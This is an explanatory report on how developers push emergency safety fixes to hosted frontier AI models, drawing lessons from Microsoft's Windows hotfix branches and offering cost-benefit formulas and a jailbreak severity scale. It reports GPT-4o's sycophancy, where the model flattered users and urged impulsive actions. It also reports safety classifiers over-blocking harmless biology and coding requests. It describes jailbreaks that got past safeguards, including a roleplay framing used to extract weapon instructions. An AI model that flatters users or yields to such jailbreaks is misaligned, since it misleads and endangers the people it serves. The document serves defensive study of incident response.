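# Emergency safety fixes to deployed AI models: would separate channels for tested updates and urgent patches reduce the risk?

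## What an emergency fix to a deployed model is, and what the two-channel proposal says

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep changing them after release, and normally put each change through a series of tests before it reaches users. An emergency fix is a change that a developer makes to a deployed model, or to the safeguards around it, before the normal tests are complete, to stop a harm that is already possible or under way. The cause may be a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, or a harmful tendency in the model's everyday answers that nobody caught before launch.

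Makers of ordinary software have issued urgent repairs, called hotfixes, for decades. For many years Microsoft kept two branches of Windows updates, one with widely tested fixes for everybody and another that also included lightly tested hotfixes for customers with a specific problem. The two-channel proposal would apply that arrangement to AI models. How well it transfers depends a good deal on what a "deployed model" is, since several separate parts produce the answer a user sees, and a developer can change each of them.

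### What is running when someone uses a frontier model

The core of a deployed AI system is the model itself, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training has set. The weights of a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude stay on servers the developer controls, and the user's device only sends and receives text. To change the weights, the developer has to train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The company trains the model on examples of ideal responses and then runs reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The same weights serve every conversation, so a change made for one topic can affect others.

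The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. It is ordinary text, so it can be edited without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how they work in Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026 with unusually strict safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Because a classifier is separate from the model, the developer can retrain it without changing the model. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. Staff then rewrote the biology classifier's rules, produced new training data from those rules and retrained it, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In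 the company's tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.

When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The news article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers could not readily tell whether the strong model or a lesser one had answered them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for one set of Fable 5 safeguards, covering work on frontier language models, and decided to make that set visible to users.

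Access rules determine who may use which version, and how much. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. People use these models through a product, such as a chat app or coding tool, with features such as a memory of earlier conversations. The product can also cause problems. Fortune described many complaints earlier in 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse. OpenAI found that in some cases the memory feature had aggravated a fault in the model.

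GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, sorts current safeguards into model, deployment and governance levels. An emergency fix belongs to the first two, because the governance-level safeguard listed, evaluation before release, informs decisions but does not change a running system. Developers typically combine several safeguards as complementary layers, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies. A developer can therefore address a flaw in one layer by changing another. If training has left a model willing to write malware when a user phrases the request oddly, the developer can put a classifier in front of the model and change the weights later. The layers differ in how fast a developer can change them and in what else the change affects.

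Whichever layer a fix changes, the developer usually applies it for everyone at once. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, took two days to roll out. Users had nothing to download, so they could not postpone it. This holds only for hosted models. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on a copy it does not hold. The two-channel proposal is also limited to hosted models.

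### How an untested fix does harm

The "normal tests" vary by company. In 2025, OpenAI listed its own: automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. A fix is an emergency fix if the developer releases it without completing all of its normal tests.

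The April 2025 update to GPT-4o led to a fairly clear case of an emergency fix. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. OpenAI describes no tests of the edit, and there was hardly time for an A/B test.

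Anthropic's best-known urgent repair fits the definition less well. On June 12, 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested it before the model came back on July 1, so no user received a half-tested fix. Suspension is on O'Brien and colleagues' list of "deployment corrections", along with limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses. Switching a model off exposes nobody to untested behaviour, though users lose the service. The two-channel proposal concerns fixes that leave the model running.

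An emergency fix can leave a flaw open while people believe it is closed. Suppose a model gives out instructions for a chemical weapon when a user asks for them as a scene in a play. The developer trains a classifier overnight on two hundred English examples, sees that it blocks them all, and announces that the flaw is gone. A university that had cut off its students' access restores it. The same request still works in Portuguese, but nobody is looking for the flaw any more.

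A fix can also solve the original problem but break something else. In another invented case, a model has been giving users dangerously wrong doses of a common painkiller. The developer adds a line to the system prompt that forbids all mention of doses, and the wrong answers stop within the hour. But nurses on a children's ward, who had been using the same app to double-check prescriptions, can no longer get doses from it.

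Anthropic's new classifier shows a mild form of this regression, even after more than two weeks of work. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how many close variants get through. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models trained to refuse a direct request may still comply when someone rephrases it, splits it into steps or puts it in another context. Missed variants mattered little in this case because, in Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found.

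Developers probably learn about regressions sooner than about vulnerabilities that a fix leaves open, because users tend to complain when a fix blocks their harmless requests, while someone who finds that an attack still works has good reason to keep quiet.

### The proposal

Under the two-channel proposal, a developer would release changes that have passed the normal tests to every user through a general channel. Urgent, lightly tested fixes would go through a restricted channel to a chosen group of users or part of the traffic, while everyone else stayed on the last tested version. Meanwhile, the developer would run the remaining tests, then merge the fix into the general channel if it passed, or withdraw it and try something else if it failed.

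Testing takes just as long under this scheme. Fewer people are exposed to an untested fix, but everyone outside the group has the original flaw for longer.

The two-channel proposal requires a test pipeline that separates tested updates from untested ones, a group to which the developer can confine an urgent fix, and a way to roll the fix back.

The pipeline matters because the two channels differ only in name unless the developer specifies which tests a change must pass to leave the restricted one. The label must also apply to combinations of changes. OpenAI believes the components of its April 2025 update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model sycophantic. A fix that passed its tests alone would need further tests after the developer merged it with the other changes in the next release.

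The developer has to be able to identify the group that receives an urgent patch quickly and reliably. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show that a company can apply different safeguards to different customers on one underlying model, at least where it knows who the customers are. In June 2026, the order required Anthropic to shut out only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The group also has to include the source of the harm. The comparison with Windows is weaker here, because a company whose server keeps crashing will ask Microsoft for the hotfix, but a person exploiting a jailbreak will not volunteer for a patch that stops it from working.

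Rolling back a model requires keeping the earlier version ready to run and being able to move traffic onto it. Even this takes time at scale. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

### What the scheme has to beat

The fair comparison for the two-channel proposal is with what developers do now, since almost any fix looks good compared with doing nothing. In an emergency, developers mostly push a quick change to everyone, return to an earlier version, or suspend access.

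An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose an open flaw causes 100 units of harm a day. A hurried fix released to everyone would remove 90% of that harm but break harmless uses worth 30 units a day, leaving a daily loss of 10 + 30 = 40. If the developer confines the fix to a tenth of the traffic, the side effects shrink to 3. If that tenth accounts for a tenth of the harm, the fix removes only 9 units and the daily loss is 91 + 3 = 94, which is slightly better than doing nothing but far worse than the present practice of releasing the fix to everyone. If the developer can choose a tenth that accounts for 80% of the harm, the fix removes 72 units and the daily loss falls to 28 + 3 = 31, which is better than present practice.

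In general terms, write *h* for the harm from the open flaw, *c* for the fraction of it that the fix removes, and *b* for the side effects if the fix reaches everyone. Let *q* be the group's share of the harm and *s* its share of the side effects. Confining the fix is then better than releasing it to everyone when

*b*(1 − *s*) > *hc*(1 − *q*),

that is, when the side effects spared outside the group outweigh the harm left open there. The formula leaves out the damage done by false confidence, which is hard to put a number on. It does make plain that a restricted channel is worth most when the side effects are heavy and the developer can find the harm.

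OpenAI already tries its ordinary updates on a small number of users in an A/B test. After the sycophancy episode, the company said it would in some cases add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer. Emergency steps, however, have gone to everyone at once, and the proposal would have to improve on those.

### Whether any developer has published such a scheme

No AI company appears to have adopted the two-channel approach for safety fixes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). These policies give little detail on repairs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve providers, found that they tend to commit to developing mitigations without specifying them in advance. Because the policies leave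 so much to companies' discretion, an outsider cannot rule out that some company runs two channels internally.

The closest thing to a published policy on emergency fixes is Anthropic's promise to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. One example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The promise does not provide for some users to receive the mitigations before others. Anthropic's release notes from April 2026 show that it runs separate "stable" and "latest" channels for Claude Code, but these control the program on a developer's machine, not the model or the safeguards on the server.

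O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a hypothetical scenario. A company discovers that people are misusing its model through swarms of automated agents, so it reimposes an hourly limit on prompts. The limit applies to all customers except those on a list drawn up beforehand, such as emergency services and energy firms, for whom a sudden interruption could be dangerous. This reverses the restricted channel, since the general public gets the urgent fix and a small, known group keeps the old version. In the inequality above, *q* stays close to 1 because the exempt customers cause almost none of the harm, and *s* drops because they would have suffered some of the worst side effects.

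## How Microsoft separated tested updates from hotfixes, and what replaced the split

Microsoft engineers explained the two-branch system for Windows in blog posts in the late 2000s, when it was in full use. By 2016 the company was abandoning most of it, partly because of problems that AI developers could also face.

### Two branches of the same code

Each time Microsoft released a new version of Windows, it split the code into two branches, according to Microsoft's *Windows Hotfixes and Updates*. One was for general distribution releases (GDR) and the other for limited distribution releases (LDR), earlier called "quick fix engineering" (QFE). Engineers built updates for all customers from the GDR branch and built hotfixes only from the LDR branch.

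A hotfix began with a bug report from an individual customer. Because that customer needed the repair quickly, Microsoft gave it only limited testing. Microsoft's *What is the difference between general distribution and limited distribution releases?* explains that engineers spent less time checking LDR fixes for regressions and incompatibilities than they spent on GDR fixes. The company relied mostly on advice to keep lightly tested code from spreading. In a standard notice, it told customers to install a hotfix only on systems with the specific problem, and to wait for the next update if the problem was not severe. Support staff were likely to ask anyone who requested a hotfix whether they had seen the fault.

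Windows tracked the branch of each component, a small part of the system made up of one or more files and their settings. Every component started on the GDR branch. When a customer installed a hotfix, the components in it moved to the LDR branch and the others stayed on their current branch, so one computer could run a lightly tested print service alongside widely tested networking code. An AI system could similarly run a lightly tested classifier in front of fully tested weights.

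A computer with a hotfix still received the general updates. Every general update package carried two versions of each file, one from each branch, and the installer picked the one that matched the component's branch. Without the version from the hotfix branch (LDR), a security update would have overwritten the hotfix and brought the customer's bug back.

A customer could return a component to the GDR branch by uninstalling every hotfix for it or by installing the next service pack, a large and thoroughly tested bundle of fixes. Microsoft built service packs from a third branch that combined the general updates, the hotfixes and some additional fixes. Hotfixes reached everyone only when a service pack came out, which was typically once a year for SQL Server, Microsoft's database software.

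### One component and four fixes

Microsoft's post uses an example with four numbered fixes to show how the branches diverged. Suppose all four concern the part of Windows that handles printing. Fixes 1 and 3 are hotfixes for two customers with unusual printers, and fixes 2 and 4 are security updates for everyone. (The printers are invented.) Computer A installs every update Microsoft offers to all customers. Computer B belongs to the customer who asked for fix 1.

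| Release | Fixes on computer A (GDR) | Fixes on computer B (LDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 1, a hotfix | none | 1 |
| Fix 2, a general update | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Fix 3, a hotfix that neither owner installs | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Fix 4, a general update | 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Fixes were cumulative within each branch, so a new package contained all the earlier fixes in that branch. That is why computer B ends up with fix 3, which its owner never requested and Microsoft had tested only lightly. Microsoft's *GDR, QFE, LDR... WTH?* warns that the same effect occurred at installation, when a customer who installed a hotfix for one bug also received every earlier non-security change to the files in the package.

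If computer A's owner later ran into the bug that fix 1 repairs and installed that fix, the installer would detect that a newer version of the component was already in place. It would then switch to the LDR version of fix 4, which Windows had stored on the disk when it installed the GDR version. Computer A would then have all four fixes too.

"Limited distribution" was therefore less limited than it sounds. Once a customer had accepted one hotfix, ordinary security updates kept delivering other customers' hotfixes for the same component. A restricted channel for AI models would have the same problem if the developer built each emergency fix on top of the last. For example, a bank that had accepted an urgent fraud classifier might also receive a half-tested filter written for a hospital in its next version.

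The split also multiplied the versions that Microsoft had to build. After the first service pack, the company supported computers both with and without it, so a general update needed four versions of each file, a GDR and an LDR version for each group. Microsoft supported only the latest service pack and the one before. Supporting older ones would have made testing take far too long, according to Microsoft's *Branching Out*.

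### Urgent security fixes went to everyone

Microsoft sent security fixes, including urgent ones, to all customers through the better-tested GDR branch, so the split between GDR and LDR did not separate routine fixes from emergency ones. Microsoft's *Description of the standard terminology* defines a security update as a "widely released" fix for a vulnerability, and a critical update as a widely released fix for a critical bug unrelated to security.

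Hotfixes were also urgent, but usually for only one customer or a handful. Microsoft chose the branch based more on how many customers needed the fix and how serious the problem was for them than on how soon they needed it. It still makes this distinction for SQL Server. According to Microsoft's *Servicing models for SQL Server*, a GDR addresses a problem with broad customer impact, security implications or both. Microsoft decides whether to issue one, and customers cannot request it. Any customer can request an on-demand hotfix if the problem has a significant impact, cannot wait for the next scheduled update and has no reasonable workaround.

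Suppose attackers are breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in file sharing. On the same day, an airline's check-in computers begin crashing because of a rare network card. Both problems need a fix within days. Under its split system, Microsoft would send the file-sharing fix to everyone through the GDR branch and the network-card fix to the airline through the LDR branch.

Most flaws that call for an emergency fix to a frontier model resemble the flaw in file sharing. A jailbreak works for anyone who learns it, and the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered ChatGPT users broadly. Under Microsoft's rules, fixes for both would have gone to everyone. The LDR branch would have suited a narrower problem, such as a model that misreads the medication tables in one hospital's software.

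Microsoft's experience is good evidence that a company can run two branches at once, but weak evidence that restricting an urgent safety fix makes it less risky, because Microsoft did not use the LDR branch for that purpose. A closer precedent is the Security Update Validation Program, one of several Microsoft test programmes described in *Microsoft Explains Its Off-Schedule Windows Updates* (Mackie, 2018). In that programme, a small group of invited participants tests security patches first, as a step towards general release.

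### Why Microsoft gave up the split

Microsoft began to reverse its advice on hotfixes in 2015. At its Ignite conference that year, it told customers to install available hotfixes proactively, especially those for crashes, hangs and data corruption, according to Microsoft's *Updated Windows Updating/Servicing Guidance (from Ignite 2015)*. It explained that it now tested hotfixes more stringently. If so, there was less need to hold them back from customers who had not yet run into the bug.

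At that point Microsoft still planned to publish many Windows updates as separate packages, each with one fix. But all updates to Windows 10, which came out that summer, would be cumulative "to improve release quality", according to a support document quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Cumulative Windows 10 updates are here to stay* (2015). Softpedia reported that Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, said users had experienced lower reliability because of a "relatively untested combination of updates".

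In August 2016 the company announced that it would take the same approach with Windows 7 and 8.1. Microsoft (2016) argued in *Further simplifying servicing models for Windows 7 and Windows 8.1* that individual patches had left different PCs running different sets of updates. These combinations caused errors, lowered the quality of updates and made testing more complex for businesses. Customers also ran into problems for which Microsoft had already released a patch, but the patch was hard to find because its distribution was limited. From October 2016 a single monthly rollup replaced the individual patches, and each rollup included the previous ones.

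If customers can install or skip each of *n* independent patches, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible configurations, or 1,024 for ten patches and more than a million for twenty. If each update includes all the earlier ones, ten updates allow only eleven configurations, counting the one with no updates. Bergson (2016), in *A Bit About the Windows Servicing Model*, contrasted a typical customer's computer, which had only some of the patches, with the fully patched machines on which Microsoft tested its updates before release. Even a well-tested update had therefore been tested in a configuration that many customers did not have.

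Hosted AI models avoid part of this problem because customers cannot choose which patches run on the developer's servers. But a developer that gave different emergency fixes to different groups would still create fragmentation. With three fixes and overlapping groups, up to eight configurations of the same model could be running at once, and testing one would not fully cover the others.

Cumulative updates also made faulty patches harder to remove. Bergson, who worked at Microsoft, explained that to remove one, customers had to remove the whole rollup, including the security fixes that worked. As a partial concession, Microsoft also offered organisations a monthly package that contained only that month's new security fixes. For some faults, administrators can now disable a single change through Known Issue Rollback.

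### Where a GDR branch survives

SQL Server still has a GDR branch, which contains only security and other critical fixes. Microsoft lets customers with the 2019, 2022 and 2025 versions choose between it and a cumulative-update branch, which contains those fixes and all the others. As with Windows hotfixes, leaving the GDR branch is easier than returning to it. A customer who has installed cumulative updates must uninstall them all to return, because Microsoft no longer issues service packs for these versions. Automatic updating delivers the cumulative version of a security release only to customers already on the cumulative-update branch, so that nobody receives the other changes without opting in.

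The two branches no longer differ much in testing, however. In 2007 Microsoft reserved GDRs for problems important enough to fix on every copy of SQL Server, and used QFEs for most of the rest. By 2016 it was testing cumulative updates to the same level as service packs, according to Microsoft's *Announcing updates to the SQL Server Incremental Servicing Model (ISM)*. It urged customers to install cumulative updates as confidently as service packs, because an earlier cumulative update had already fixed many of the problems customers reported.

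A customer who stays on the GDR branch today mainly gets fewer changes, which suits someone who doesn't want to disturb a working database. Some users of AI models have a similar interest. A hospital that has checked a model against its own records may want the safety fixes without an unrelated change to the model's writing style. But such a branch would hold well-tested safety fixes, so it would not serve as the proposal's restricted channel. Microsoft also narrowed the SQL Server arrangement in 2022, when it moved customers on Linux to the cumulative-update branch alone.

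### How urgent Windows fixes reach users in 2026

Microsoft publishes its regular Windows updates on the second Tuesday of each month. It reserves unscheduled releases, called out-of-band updates, for urgent fixes to security vulnerabilities and to quality problems that affect many devices. Out-of-band updates are always cumulative and replace the preceding monthly update. Microsoft makes critical ones available automatically through the update systems that organisations use, as it does with monthly updates. It places noncritical ones only in the Microsoft Update Catalog, a website where customers can choose to download them.

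Customers can therefore still put off some urgent fixes, but Microsoft no longer keeps the fixes on a separate branch. Anyone who skips a noncritical fix in the catalog gets it with a later monthly update. In its rules for out-of-band updates, Microsoft does not specify how much testing the updates receive.

Many of these updates repair faults introduced by the regular, tested ones. Microsoft lists four out-of-band updates for Windows Server 2025 between October 2025 and April 2026 that fixed such faults. One monthly update had stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the recovery tools. Another made servers that handle logins restart repeatedly, which could leave an organisation's staff unable to sign in. The fixes arrived between four and eleven days after the faulty updates.

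Microsoft's regular monthly release on September 8, 2026, fixed a record 974 vulnerabilities. Within a week Microsoft had issued six emergency patches for failures that the release had caused, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Releases Emergency Patch to Fix RDS Vulnerability*. One patch restored remote desktop connections and folders shared with some virtual machines. Muncaster reported that it also fixed a fault that had silenced certain USB audio devices, but Microsoft's *September 8, 2026—KB5124008 (OS Builds 26200.9445 and 26100.9445)* (2026) describes that repair as partial. The number of vulnerabilities to fix is unlikely to fall soon. In July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* explained that AI was making it possible to find more flaws faster, and promised stronger validation of updates.

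Microsoft sometimes limits an urgent fix to the computers that have the fault. In January 2026, it offered one emergency fix through Windows Update only to PCs that had installed one of the updates responsible for the problem. It can also hold back the regular update. Bowden (2026) reported in *Windows 11 KB5121767 update released to address major reliability issues* that in July 2026 Microsoft blocked that month's release on certain Dell PCs, then issued an emergency fix for unexpected shutdowns and overheating. Microsoft can restrict updates this way because it can detect which machines are affected. Detecting which people are about to try a jailbreak is much harder.

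Windows now has a new pair of update tracks. Some machines are enrolled in hotpatching, which installs security updates without a restart. They periodically install a full "baseline" update, which does need a restart, and receive smaller hotpatches in the months between. According to Microsoft, Windows Autopatch, its service for managing organisations' updates, began turning hotpatching on by default in May 2026. For the servers that kept restarting in April 2026, Microsoft released a standard fix through the catalog and, for enrolled machines, a hotpatch through Windows Update.

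The second track is meant to avoid restarts, and Microsoft does not present either track as less tested. Hotpatches can also cause faults. KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* reported that Microsoft issued an emergency hotpatch in November 2026 because that month's regular hotpatch could crash servers.

### The October 2025 server fix

In October 2025 Microsoft sent an urgent fix to machines on an update track that should not have received it. The flaw was in Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), which organisations use to distribute Microsoft's updates to their own computers. It let attackers run code on the server remotely, and they were already exploiting it, according to Petri's *Microsoft’s WSUS Fix Accidentally Breaks Hotpatching on Windows Server 2025*. Neowin's *Microsoft shares Windows Server KB5070881 KB5070879 KB5070884 OOB updates for CVE-2025-59287*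 noted that only servers with WSUS switched on were vulnerable.

Microsoft released an out-of-band update for Windows Server 2025 on October 23, 2025, and briefly offered it to all machines running that system, including those enrolled for hotpatching. Microsoft's *October 23, 2025—KB5070881 (OS Build 26100.6905) Out-of-band* (2025) reports only that a "very limited number" of enrolled machines installed it. The update closed the security hole but also took those machines off the hotpatch track, apparently because it replaced the baseline their hotpatches depended on.

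The fix worked on these servers, but Microsoft caused damage by offering it too widely. Enrolled servers without WSUS had nothing to gain from it. A stricter check on which servers should receive the update would have prevented the damage, which supports the proposal's emphasis on defining the group in advance. But the mistake was possible only because Microsoft maintained two tracks, and an AI developer with two channels would take on the same risk. The developer could correct such a mistake more easily, since it could move customers back to the right version on its own servers.

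Microsoft corrected the offer so that only machines outside the hotpatch programme received the original update. On October 24 it released a separate fix for enrolled machines, described in *October 24, 2025—KB5070893 (OS Build 26100.6905) Security Update* (2025). The new fix left the baseline unchanged and required a restart only on servers with WSUS enabled. Administrators who had downloaded the first update but not yet installed it could get the right one by pausing and resuming updates. Both versions of the fix also stopped WSUS from displaying the details of synchronisation errors. Microsoft said it had removed this feature temporarily because of the security hole.

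Servers that had already installed the first update could not receive hotpatches until the next baseline update, much as a Windows component on the LDR branch had once been stuck there until the next service pack. In November and December they received ordinary monthly updates, which required restarts. The baseline update of January 13, 2026 made them eligible for hotpatches again, according to Microsoft's *January 13, 2026—KB5073379 (OS Build 26100.32230)* (2026), and the next hotpatch was due in February. The January update also broke some remote connections and made some programs freeze when they used files in cloud storage, and Microsoft had to issue out-of-band updates for both problems.

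## Judging whether a flaw is urgent enough to skip the full tests

Microsoft releases an out-of-band update when it judges that waiting for the next regular date would do more damage than hurrying. An AI developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a live model has to make the same judgement, usually with poorer information about the harm from either choice.

### Weighing the delay against a defective fix

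Suppose the developer has a fix ready, and the rest of the normal tests would take another *T* days. Releasing the fix now prevents some harm during those days but raises the chance of releasing a defective fix. Shipping now is better than finishing the tests first when

*h* × *e* × *T* > (*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>) × *L* × *d*.

On the left, *h* is the harm per day from the open flaw and *e* is the share of it that the fix stops (the same fraction as *c* in the earlier inequality). Multiplying them by *T* gives the harm the developer would allow by waiting. On the right, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that the fix is defective without the tests and *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance with them. *L* is the daily loss from a defective fix, and *d* is the number of days until the developer notices the defect, assuming it then withdraws the fix at once. The inequality uses the difference between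 the two chances because even full tests miss some defects, so the developer runs that risk either way.

In an invented example, a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, the fix would stop 80% of it, and the tests will take five more days. The fix has a 20% chance of being defective without the tests and a 7% chance with them. A defective fix would do 100 units of harm a day for two days. Waiting would allow 10 × 0.8 × 5 = 40 units of preventable harm. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a defect by 13 percentage points, which adds an expected 0.13 × 100 × 2 = 26 units, so the developer should ship the fix now. If the jailbreak does only 2 units of harm a day, waiting allows 8 units, less than the 26 from skipping the tests, and the developer should finish the tests. The break-even point is 6.5 units a day.

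The result also depends heavily on *d*. In the first case, shipping is better only if the developer notices a defect within about three days. The developer can limit *d* by continuing the tests after release, as the two-channel proposal requires. By definition, the tests would catch the extra defects, so the developer finds them within *T* days even if no user complains. In the worst case *d* equals *T*, the two cancel out, and the comparison becomes *h* × *e* against (*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>) × *L*. With the invented numbers that is 8 against 13, which favours waiting. A developer that wants to ship early therefore needs a way to find defects faster than its own test schedule would.

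### The numbers that are hardest to estimate

The developer knows *T* fairly well, since it runs the tests. The harm per day, *h*, is much harder to estimate, especially for rare disasters. Suppose a jailbreak helps people make a chemical weapon, and an attack would cause a million units of harm. If the chance of an attack is one in ten thousand per day, *h* is 100. If the chance is one in a million, *h* is 1. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that much. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer should ship under the first estimate (400 against 26) but wait under the second (4 against 26).

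The share of harm the fix stops, *e*, is also uncertain, because tests against the reported technique don't cover the variants attackers will try next.

Even the chance of a defect is harder to define for a model than for ordinary software, where a patch either crashes the machine or doesn't. Nearly every safety classifier has false positives, and Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The developer therefore has to decide before releasing a fix how many additional false positives would make it defective. If it decides afterward, it will be tempted to accept whatever number the fix produced.

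### How often software fixes go wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes running at once, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

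The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), which summarises the study, adds that almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, data corruption or security problems. It puts much of the blame on tight deadlines, which leave testers too little time to look for regressions. Developers also concentrate on the reported bug and often don't check for other places that need the same fix. The earlier example of a classifier that blocks a request in English but not in Portuguese shows this mistake.

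The post also quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a writer on software quality, that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. The invented values of *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are close to these figures, but that is only weak evidence for them. Neither source compares similar fixes with and without full tests, so the difference between *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> is still a guess, even for software.

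Security patches may fail somewhat less often. Researchers searched the change histories of open-source projects for follow-up repairs and estimated that about 7% of security fixes left part of the vulnerability open and about 5% introduced new errors. Both estimates are probably low, because the researchers could find only follow-ups that mentioned the original fix or vulnerability. In the cases they checked by hand, the median gap before the follow-up was 33 days for a fix that broke something and about 180 days for an incomplete one. For AI models too, *d* is probably much larger for an incomplete fix than for one that breaks something.

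Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out a similar comparison for system administrators deciding when to install a vendor's patch. An administrator should install it at the first time *t* when

*p*<sub>fail</sub>(*t*) × *e*<sub>recover</sub> + *e*<sub>patch</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>breach</sub>(*t*) × *e*<sub>breach</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>fail</sub> is the chance that the patch is bad, and *p*<sub>breach</sub> is the chance of a break-in without it. The three *e* terms are the costs of recovering from a bad patch, installing the patch and recovering from a break-in. Over time, *p*<sub>fail</sub> falls as others install the patch and report faults or find none, while *p*<sub>breach</sub> rises as attack tools spread.

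To estimate the chance that a patch is faulty, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had patched 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, or 18%. It took a median of 17.5 days for someone to announce that a patch was faulty, and 500 days in one case. Three of the 19 replacement patches were faulty too. Beattie and colleagues suggested installing patches either 10 or 30 days after release, because the risk of an undiscovered fault levelled off around those points.

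Beattie and colleagues remarked in a footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everybody followed it, presumably because nobody would be left to find the faults. Users of a hosted model normally all get a fix at the same time, so the developer learns nothing about the fix by waiting unless it runs tests in the meantime. This is an argument for a restricted channel, since the developer would learn from the group that gets the fix early.

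Ioannidis, Pym and Williams modelled the timing of patches in large organisations as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability. They cautioned that practical use would typically require more detail, such as how critical each part of a system is to the business. For an AI model, the corresponding detail is who depends on it. A fix that blocks questions about drug doses does far more harm to a hospital than to a student writing an essay, so a single value of *L* for all users can be badly wrong.

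### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A developer can rarely calculate *h* in the first hours after a report, so it needs a rougher way to rank flaws. Software companies rate the severity of vulnerabilities with a shared method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks when Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. Anthropic wrote the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using strong models in cyber defence.

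The scale has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, can score zero.

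The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A score of zero for capability gain sets the level at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields only a harmless example of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

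The computed level is a floor. Graders may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to mitigate it.
- It combines with other open jailbreaks into something materially worse.

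Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in very widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because by assumption no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

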